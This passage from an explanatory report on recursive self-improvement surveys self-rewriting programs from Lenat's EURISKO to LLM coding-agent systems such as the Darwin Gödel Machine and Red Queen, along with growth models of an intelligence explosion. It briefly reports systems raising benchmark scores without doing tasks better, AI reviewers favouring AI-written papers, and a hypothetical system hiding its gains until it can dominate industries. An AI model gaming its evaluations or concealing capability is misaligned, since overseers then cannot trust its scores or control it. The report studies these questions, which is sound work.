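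Wang suggests that a practical system could instead score each program on program-design tasks that can be evaluated. He leaves open how well the process works when the score is noisy or biased. The model also treats every step as taking the same amount of time, although one program may take a second to write a candidate and another a year. Programs in the model don't learn from their failed attempts.

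### Two different logarithms

Mahoney's bound on information also involves log n, but his n is the number of versions in the chain, and the logarithm limits how many bits the latest version can have gained. Wang's n is the number of programs to choose from, and the logarithm measures how many steps it takes to reach the best one.

In a list of 2²⁰ programs, 20 bits are enough to pick out any entry. A system that already contains the list can therefore move from the worst program to the best while gaining only about 20 bits. Mahoney's bound allows this gain but doesn't cover how long the search takes, which could be a million trials without guidance or far fewer with Wang's score.

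Random choices count as outside information, so Mahoney's bound doesn't directly cover Wang's process. It applies, with n as the number of steps, if the system starts with the list, the scores and a fixed formula that generates the random numbers. The scores already determine which program is best, so the system gains almost no information by finding it.

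## What self-rewriting programs have achieved

Wang's simulation scores programs perfectly, which no real system does. Builders of self-improving programs had only rough tests and limited computing time, and for decades their programs stalled early. Programs built around language models have gone much further since 2023, although people still supply the model and nearly always the test.

### The early programs

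In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called AM, short for Automated Mathematician. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of each new concept. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how AM started from sets and arrived at numbers, multiplication, primes and even Goldbach's conjecture. After about 200 discoveries its results got worse. The share of good concepts among its new ones fell from 62.5% to below 10%, and it began exploring concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which AM could not change.

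His next program, EURISKO, stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could apply heuristics to heuristics. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a war game whose players design a fleet on a fixed budget. EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles and produced a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while most opponents built about 20 expensive ones. It won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982 under new rules. Lenat had read the results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and weeded out mistakes, and he gave himself 60% of the credit.

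EURISKO made some of its own code more efficient, but improving its heuristics was much harder. AM had written its concepts as short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful one. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the same kinds of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule. He had to develop a new language in which small changes usually made sense. He also let EURISKO modify the code that controlled its choice of tasks, but this always led to bugs.

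Mike Perry's 1984 doctoral project was a more direct attempt. *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Hal Finney, 1999) describes it as two copies of one program, a doctor and a patient. The doctor changed the patient's heuristics, gave it a fixed time to work on a problem such as finding a short round trip through a set of cities, and used the result to decide what to change next. After a while, a copy of the improved patient replaced the doctor. Perry hoped that better doctors would produce still better patients, so that ability would grow exponentially. Instead, the process stopped after two or three rounds, when the doctor could find nothing more to improve.

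Finney suggests that the program reached a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse, and that each gain in skill made the code harder to improve. Suppose each round makes the program 10% more skilled but 20% more complicated. After five rounds it is 1.6 times as skilled, but it has to improve a program 2.5 times as complicated. Finney gives no such measurements for Perry's program, which could have stalled just because it had few possible changes to try.

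After many such failures, some researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". John Storrs Hall describes their case in *Self-improving AI* (2007). They cited the record of failure and argued that any fast learner must favour some kinds of answer over others, which limits what it can learn. Hall rejected the conclusion. He pointed out that by the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, and that the scientific community keeps learning although each scientist has limits. Both examples involve constant contact with the outside world, so they provide little evidence about a closed program. Hall also expected early human-level AI systems to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which was a poor forecast.

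### STOP: improving the improver

Lenat struggled because small changes to a heuristic rarely made sense. Language models, which have learned from large amounts of code, often propose sensible changes. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used a language model to build a short program that improves its own code.

They call this program an improver. It takes a score function u, a current solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution I(u, s, L). The first version, I₀, asks the model for several better solutions and returns the one with the highest score. A good improver is one that produces good solutions, so its own score is

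û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks.

Writing a better improver is now a task like any other, with û as the score function. I₀ can therefore work on its own code, and each successor can do the same:

I₁ = I₀(û, I₀, L), I₂ = I₁(û, I₁, L), and so on.

The language model and the score functions stay fixed. The gate, the code that picks the best candidate, is part of the improver, so a later version of the improver may use a different selection rule.

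The main test resembles the hidden rule in Lu's model. Each string of ten bits has a label that shows whether the sum of certain hidden bits is even or odd, but some labels are wrong. The solution has to predict the labels of new strings. Over three rounds, the average result of five runs rose with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A loop of this kind therefore makes itself worse unless its source of proposals is good enough.

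GPT-4 proposed several well-known search methods for the improver, including genetic algorithms. These methods proved useful elsewhere. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tried it on five tasks that had played no part in its development:

| Task | Starting solution | First improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
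| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Hidden bits with no wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The gains range from 1.5 points to nearly 54. Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. They also note that an improver that does better on these tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

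### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A larger experiment followed in 2025. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, a language model whose scaffold lets it run commands and edit files. The agent's task is to fix problems in software, and since its scaffold is also software, it can work on that too. The system keeps an archive of every working version. Each round has five steps:

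1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds the feature to its own code to make a child.
4. The child attempts tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

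The agent's tools, prompts and working methods can all change. The language models, the benchmark and the rules for managing the archive stay fixed.

This gate is deliberately far from sound, because a child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. Scores matter when the system picks parents. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

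The rule favours agents that solve more tasks, but it also gives those with few working children a chance. An agent that solves half its tasks but already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.047 for a childless agent that solves only 20%.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

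| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working version only | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the system made almost no progress, because a bad change handicaps every later version. In the full SWE-bench run, the lineage that led to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A rule accepting only agents that scored higher than their parents would have ended that lineage at round 4.

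The version in which the first agent makes all the changes is the most relevant to recursion, because its agents get better at their tasks but the program that rewrites them does not. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system, so more than half of the improvement needed no recursion. The remaining 10 or 11 points may overstate the benefit of recursion, because both systems ran for the same number of rounds but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 with a fixed rewriter. However, the cheaper version's gains tapered off quickly, so spending more on it might not have closed the gap.

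Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better is also better at rewriting itself. They have some direct evidence, since 51.3% of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent did all the rewriting. But this counts only working children, which may be no better than their parents.

The Polyglot score also shows the effect of choosing the best of many agents on a small test, where an agent can come first partly through luck. The winner solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, where the starting agent solved 14.2%. The improvement was still repeatable, as three runs averaged 40.7% on the 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

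Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might make. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, to replace a single passage instead of rewriting the file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose among them. Some of the improvement carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%.

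The agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well. With the two Claude models, it scored only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent, a gain of roughly three tasks out of 225. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven too. The SWE-bench agent raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, while the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. A search may therefore find generally useful methods or ways to compensate for one model's weaknesses, and the score on the original benchmark is not enough to tell which.

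Each run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best proprietary ones.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that an agent's own success rate is a poor predictor of what its descendants achieve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore chooses parents by the record of the whole family. Its name refers to Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

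The system adds up the successes S and failures F of an agent and all its descendants, and calculates S/(S + F). Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests but its descendants pass only 6 of 30. The family's rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. Agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 20 of 30, which gives 24 out of 40, or 60%. The system is more likely to develop B further, although A itself scored higher. For each family, it draws a success rate at random from those that would fit the results so far, and it picks the family with the highest draw, so a family with few tests still gets some chances.

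In the Huxley system, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents write the changes, while the language model, benchmark and search rules stay fixed. The Huxley system also decides after each step whether to create another agent or test an existing one. After N tests, it creates a new agent only if the archive holds no more than about N^0.6 agents. A run of 8,000 tests therefore produces about 220 agents, or one for every 36 tests, so most of the effort goes into finding out which agents are good.

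This is close to the score in Wang's 2018 model, which also ranked a program by what it leads to. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true family rates could do everything a Gödel machine does. A real system has only estimates from a few dozen tests, and the theorem does not establish how good a search based on those estimates will be.

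### Changing the test as well

Fixed tests have limits. Agents may solve nearly all of a test, some tasks have no automatic test, and some systems have raised their scores without doing the task better. Iacob and colleagues therefore built a system that improves its evaluators along with its agents. They named it after the Red Queen hypothesis, the biologist Leigh Van Valen's idea that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

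Each version in the archive contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge the results, and a part that rewrites all of this code, including itself. The language model stays fixed, as does the software that runs the search and counts the scores. In each stage of the search, one evaluator judges every agent while the system develops possible replacements for that evaluator and tests them on examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. At the end of the stage, the best replacement takes over if it does better on these examples than the current evaluator. The system then discards all the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

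To allow for luck, the system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate, a success rate that the true one exceeds with about 95% probability. An agent that passes 5 tests out of 5 gets an estimate of 0.61, and one that passes 9 out of 10 gets 0.64, so the second ranks higher. If the estimates are off by up to three points, the gate for evaluators may still accept a new evaluator that is up to six points worse than the old one.

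The main experiment used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The evolving code attempted the tasks and also learned to review proposed solutions. For comparison, Iacob and colleagues ran HGM-H, a Huxley-style search in which the rewriting part could also change but the evaluator could not. The table shows the share of 28 unseen tasks that each final agent solved at each of the model's reasoning settings. Both searches had used the low setting.

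| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | HGM-H | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The Red Queen agent comes first in every row, but its lead over HGM-H at the low setting is only two of 28 tasks, 23 against 21. Each search was run only once, so the results don't establish that the method is reliably better. On Polyglot, the Red Queen agent solved 71.7% of 166 unseen tasks and the HGM-H agent 69.9%, a difference of three tasks, though the Red Queen search was cheaper.

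The table also shows how the gain depends on the model. The Red Queen scaffold adds 13 points at the low setting, 9 at the medium one and less than 3 at the high one. Apparently the evolved scaffold does some of the work that the model does by itself when it reasons for longer. The standard scaffold at medium does slightly better than the HGM-H agent at low, which took a search of 429 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) to produce. However, the search only has to be run once, while longer reasoning uses more tokens on every task.

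HGM-H found no better agent in the rest of its run, while the Red Queen search kept improving and found its best agent after 587 million tokens. Later gains can be expensive. In an experiment on writing scientific papers, four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the HGM-H agent's papers on average. A Red Queen search that cost about the same reached 38.8%. Using five times as many tokens raised this to only 40.5%, while the cost at list prices rose from roughly $200 to $1,100.

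These acceptance rates depend heavily on the reviewer. The HGM-H reviewer accepted 81% of the papers from the cheaper Red Queen search, while an older, human-designed reviewer accepted 2%. No human reviewer saw any of these papers. The HGM-H reviewer also accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, and agreed with the real decisions on human-written papers 80% of the time.

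Proof writing gave a weaker result. On 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best Red Queen agent scored 4.33 points out of 7 on average. A fixed program that people designed for such problems scored 4.07, a difference well within the margin of error. But the fixed program earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of its gradings compared with 48.3% for the agent.

### Algorithms, research and weights

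AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs other than itself. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it. Language models propose changes, and the system builds on the versions that score well. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays fixed. By this report's definition, a run of AlphaEvolve is not recursive self-improvement, because the improved program does not carry on the search.

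AlphaEvolve's discoveries can still improve AlphaEvolve indirectly. Chen and colleagues count it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. For example, it might find an algorithm that makes training a language model 2% cheaper, then use the next model trained with that algorithm to propose better changes. This is feedback in Good's broad sense, and it depends on people to choose the problems and decide when to train another model.

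Other systems automate parts of AI research. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes Frontis-MA1, which evolves programs for machine-learning engineering by running them and keeping what works. AIDE² rewrites the research agent itself. Liu and colleagues point out that the program that does the rewriting stays fixed during the main run, so a series of better research agents does not show that the process producing them has improved. When researchers did compare a revised improver with the original, the two tied, as reported earlier.

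Of the 1,250 papers Chen and colleagues surveyed, 139 were on automated research. They describe a problem called "scientific amnesia", in which results improve from one project to the next but the system learns nothing about how to do research. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots or simulated bodies, similarly finds that many agents improve but few change their method of improvement for the better.

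Few of these systems change the weights of the language model they run on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent could rewrite its own training code, but they left this for later because training is expensive. A new scaffold can be tested as soon as it is written, while new weights first require a training run. Cheaper methods change only a small part of the model. GENOME, for example, applies mutation and selection to a small set of additional weights, according to Zhang and colleagues' work on self-simulating programs. Tan and colleagues' system also changes weights.

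Small networks make such loops affordable. In another of Iacob and colleagues' experiments, an agent wrote reward functions, the rules that determine how many points a simulated four-legged robot gets for its movements. A standard learning algorithm then trained a new controller for the robot with each reward function. The search used only walking tasks, and the final test was jumping. All five searches in which an obstacle in the robot's path grew over time led to robots that could jump, compared with three of the five in which the walking task stayed the same. Each search trained about 300 controllers and cost about $25. However, only the controllers' weights changed, and the language model that wrote the reward functions stayed the same.

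Other recent systems change their scaffolds differently. Live-SWE-Agent improves its scaffold while working on a task, mainly by making new tools. Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement passes the history of accepted changes on to later generations, so earlier successes influence later proposals. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) notes that its own outer procedure stays fixed, unlike that of the hyperagents.

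A system has to find out what went wrong before it can make a sensible repair, whichever parts of itself it can change. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* cites a study of failures in groups of cooperating agents. Working from the written record, the best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. This difficulty may be one reason progress slows after a system has fixed the obvious faults.

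### Compared with Mahoney's conditions

Nearly all self-rewriting systems built on language models use outside information and an outside judge, both of which Mahoney wanted to exclude. The language model has learned from a huge amount of human text and code before the first round begins, and a benchmark written by people measures how well each version does. Mahoney's bound on information therefore does not apply directly to these systems.

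The bound does apply if we count the models, the benchmark, the search rules and a fixed source of random numbers as part of version 1. The 80th agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine then contains at most about 15 bits more than version 1, plus a constant, although the best score rose from 20% to 50%. This is not very informative, because version 1 then includes all the weights of the language models.

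Each of the benchmark's pass-or-fail results carries at most one bit, so the 12,288 evaluations in most of the main Red Queen runs supply at most 1.5 kilobytes of information. The records of failed attempts supply more, since they contain error messages and sometimes the tests themselves. But much of the programming knowledge in the new code presumably comes from the language model, so a self-improving scaffold is largely a way to find out which of the model's suggestions work.

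The early programs come closer to meeting Mahoney's conditions. Lenat let AM run without adding anything, and Perry's program received little beyond its starting code and some problems to solve. Both quickly ran out of improvements. But they were so small that their failure is weak evidence about what a large closed system could do.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that decides what to keep without using benchmark scores. It tries various changes, inspects the resulting code and combines the parts that fit together. This comes closer than the other systems to meeting Mahoney's requirement that the parent judge its own children, but the parent's judgement still comes from a language model trained on human work. The Red Queen system also develops its own judges, but each must do well on examples whose answers came from outside the system.

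## How fast improvement could compound

Mahoney's model can't show how fast improvement happens, because it counts the versions in a chain and not the time each one takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the model's log n limit on information as growth with the logarithm of time, which is right only if versions appear at a steady rate.

### The growth equation

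The simplest equation for a system that puts its gains back into its own improvement is

dS/dt = c · S^p.

Here S is the system's level, dS/dt is the rate at which the level rises, and c sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the current level raises the rate. At p = 0 the level has no effect on the rate, as when people do all the work of improving a program.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 online debate in which Yudkowsky uses a bond to explain the difference between linear and compound growth. If the bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the payments total $30 after three years, which is linear growth (p = 0). An owner who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth (p = 1).

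Suppose that c is 1 per year and S starts at 1. The solutions for three values of p are:

- p = 0.5: S = (1 + t/2)²
- p = 1: S = eᵗ
- p = 1.5: S = 1/(1 − t/2)²

| Years | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 36 |
| p = 1 | 1.11 | 2.72 | 4.5 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.11 | 4 | 16 | 400 | no value |

With p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p = 1, every doubling takes about eight months. With p = 1.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into two years. No machine could become infinite, so the equation must stop being valid before then, when something it leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, limits the system.

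The three cases are almost identical in the first few weeks. A measurement error of 1% would hide the difference between them, so a short run of self-improvement is poor evidence about p.

### What fixes the exponent

Let S be the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run, as a multiple of the starting number. Better software raises S, and more researchers can put in more effort. But people and programs tend to find the easy ideas first, so the next doubling may take more work than the last. If research effort grows as S^a and the work needed for each doubling grows as S^b, then

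p = 1 + a − b.

When a and b are equal, effort grows as fast as difficulty, so every doubling takes the same time and p is 1. The next table assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, so a = 1, and again sets c at 1 per year.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | b | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 0 | 2 | no limit as one year approaches |
| 1.4 times | 0.5 | 1.5 | no limit as two years approach |
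| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 22,000 after ten years |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 | 0.5 | 36 after ten years |
| 4 times | 2 | 0 | 11 after ten years |

A fixed supply of hardware for experiments lowers a. If researchers have to share the same computers for their tests, four times as many of them might make only twice as much progress, so a would be 0.5 instead of 1. When each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, this change lowers p from 1 to 0.5 and the level after ten years from 22,000 to 36.

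Some bottlenecks are stricter. If a tenth of the time in each project goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster. As the system approaches that limit, a falls towards 0, and if b is still 1, growth becomes linear.

A better system may get round part of this by choosing more informative experiments or making each one cheaper. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* makes a related point about a growth model in which a single stock of ideas raises productivity on every task. It argues that, in practice, there are strong incentives to aim innovation at the tasks that hold up the rest. That helps only where a better method exists, and it can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

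### Solomonoff's infinity point

Apparently the earliest worked model of this kind comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the inventors of what people now call Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from a time when machines can do the work of human computer scientists and people are buying more of them. Let N be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The model has two equations:

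dN/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · N

The first describes spending at a constant rate R on artificial researchers, which get cheaper as x rises. In the second, computing power per dollar improves faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of the original size would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dN/dt = A(N² − 1)/2 + R.

Once N is large, the N² term dominates, and N follows the growth equation with p = 2. For any positive R, N goes to infinity at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has, this happens after about 4.5 years. It takes about 11 years if R = 0.1 and about 21 if R = 0.01, so a budget 100 times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long.

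He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the field had the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. If prices halved every four years, 10,000 such machines would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on makes R = 0.1. The community would then take more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold, but only about another year to reach a hundred times its original size.

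Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he predicted only an increase by a factor of at least 100. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price falls had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. His equations also leave out any rise in the difficulty of further improvement. If each doubling of x took twice as much research as the last, and everything else in the R = 0.1 case stayed the same, the community would be less than four times its original size after 11 years, and there would be no infinity point.

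Yudkowsky gives a shorter calculation with the same exponent. If human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, researchers who run on those computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second, four and a half for the third, and so on, so computer speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe the figure, but he thinks researchers who speed up along with their computers should beat the old trend by a wide margin, unless chips happen to become much harder to improve just as AI takes over the work.

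The history of chips gives him some support. Intel had to spend exponentially more money and researchers' time on each generation, but computing power grew faster than the spending, so b, in the terms used above, was less than 1. However, much of that spending went on factories and equipment, which a faster mind would still have to wait for.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

For Yudkowsky, the central question is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. He introduces it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction grows exponentially if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1.

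For improvements, k is the number of further improvements that each one makes possible. If people make 100 improvements and k is 0.5, the process stops after a total of about 200. If k is 0.9, the total is about 1,000, so a process that dies out can still produce a large gain.

How fast improvement compounds also depends on how long each cycle takes. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Similarly, a system that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement goes through far fewer cycles in the same time than one that can rewrite its software in an afternoon.

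Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- In an *intelligence fizzle*, k is below 1. Improvements run out, and AI at the level of a great scientist may not be worth its cost.
- In an *intelligence combustion*, k is slightly above 1, as he takes it to be in the world economy. AI raises the growth rate gradually as it takes over more of the work.
- In an *intelligence explosion*, k is well above 1 and the cycles are short, so one system improves enormously before anyone can react.

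According to the argument that self-improvement would fizzle, most searches take exponentially more work for each further step. An AI that invests w units of work then gains only log(w). In base 10, a million units of work gain 6. Reinvesting those 6 raises the total gain to log(1,000,006), or about 6.000003, and later rounds add practically nothing.

That calculation counts the gain as six more units of work, used once. If the gain instead makes the system more productive for as long as it runs, progress still slows drastically but doesn't stop.

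Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against the idea that self-improvement would fizzle out. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to find, at least up to the human level. This is reasonable evidence about blind search over that range, but it is much less clear whether it applies to engineers or to minds beyond the human level.

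In 2008 he went further and argued that a system that feeds its improvements back into itself should "either flatline or blow up". His examples of flatlining were a compiler that optimises itself once and Lenat's EURISKO. He thought only an extremely precise law of diminishing returns would produce growth at a pace people could follow.

The growth equation doesn't support that. With c at 1 per year, every p from 0.3 to 0.9 gives a rise of between about 20-fold and about 1,000-fold over ten years, which is neither a flat line nor an explosion. Even with p = 1.1, the level takes ten years to diverge. Growth slow enough to watch doesn't require a precise value of p, though exactly exponential growth does. Yudkowsky doubted that solving such equations could describe a self-improving AI, and his informal argument doesn't give enough support to the claim about a narrow gap.

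### Does ability rise in proportion?

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) treats the proportionality thesis as the most important assumption in Good's argument. If it holds, and each generation is 10% better than the last and takes the same time to build, growth is exponential. If the gains halve each time, as in the earlier example against Good, the total improvement stays limited.

Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of what he calls structural obstacles. The others are that human intelligence may be close to the highest possible, or that people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He also considers correlation obstacles, where a system gets better at programming, for example, without getting better at science or anything else people care about. Manifestation obstacles stop a capable system from using its capacity. Examples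 are a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build the successor. He thinks decisions not to build it are the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

Against diminishing returns, he argues that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average one, yet Turing designed a computer and most people design nothing of importance. However, one success of this size doesn't show that the next 10% of ability would bring another, because Turing could build on the work of many others and nobody can invent the computer a second time.

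In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) finds the growth assumptions behind arguments like this one scientifically implausible. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, where exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but computers have not become 33 million times as intelligent.

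How bad that is depends on the scale used to measure improvement. A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, wherever the two are on the scale. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers concedes that an argument for an intelligence explosion that works on one measure of intelligence almost certainly fails on another, such as the logarithm of the first. For the growth equation, the useful measure is how much a system speeds up research, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

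Chess programs have also improved through better software, which hardware figures leave out. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700. By Yudkowsky's figures, the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. A self-improving program works mainly on its software, where the returns may be quite different from those on hardware.

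The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes and criticises a model by the writer Ramez Naam in which successive AI designs bring diminishing returns. In one version, difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, and a designer at level 1 can build a system at level 2. That system can handle twice the difficulty, so it can build one at level 2.83. The next is at level 3.36, and the levels approach a limit of 4.

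The result depends on each designer having the same amount of time and starting from nothing. If each system instead adds to its predecessor's work, the same square law gives steady linear growth. That still supports Naam's conclusion that there would be no runaway, but it removes his upper limit.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Naam holds resources fixed, while a capable system could obtain more computers. It adds that a problem can be intractable in theory but manageable in practice. Finding the shortest round trip through a large set of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet programs have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Difficulty may rise much more slowly for a designer who needs a good successor rather than the best possible one.

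In 2012, Marcus Hutter asked what exactly would explode in an intelligence explosion. If a society of simulated researchers and its whole simulated world run on a computer that becomes twice as fast, people outside see the society do twice as much in a year. The researchers are faster but no more intelligent, and they don't notice the change because their clocks have sped up too.

Chalmers separates the two in a similar way and then combines them. Suppose that each generation takes two years of its own time to design another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Measured from outside, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. After ten generations, the machines are about a thousand times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent.

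### One system or a whole economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, accepts that growth could become very fast. According to Yudkowsky, he has predicted that with AI the world economy would take between a month and a year to double. Doubling every month would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. Hanson disputes that a single system could grow this fast on its own while everyone else makes no progress.

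To make the case, he imagines a company called UberTool whose tools can each help improve the others. It keeps every improvement to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He suggests that the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up.

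Hanson's explanation is that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that innovation in general consists mostly of small advances, with occasional bigger ones. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a longer list of his reasons, including that a system's high-level design had made only a modest difference to its performance in 60 years of AI research, and that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware.

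Engelbart's tools helped people write and communicate, but people still had to do the thinking, so *a* in the growth equation was small. His team's failure is therefore weak evidence about a system that does the research itself and could run many copies to look for many small insights at once. It is better evidence that one brilliant idea is unlikely to be enough.

Yudkowsky argued that growth spreads only as far as knowledge does. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, largely because China could import knowledge that others had produced. Early humans, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, who could not borrow their genes. He expected AI projects to be more like species because they shared little code, but he admitted that chess programs had improved faster once people began publishing their code.

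Hanson bases his own forecast of the pace on history. He treats the arrival of humans, farming and industry as three jumps in the growth rate and expects another, with a transition lasting roughly a decade. The post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions what justifies extending this trend, and three cases are very few to extrapolate from.

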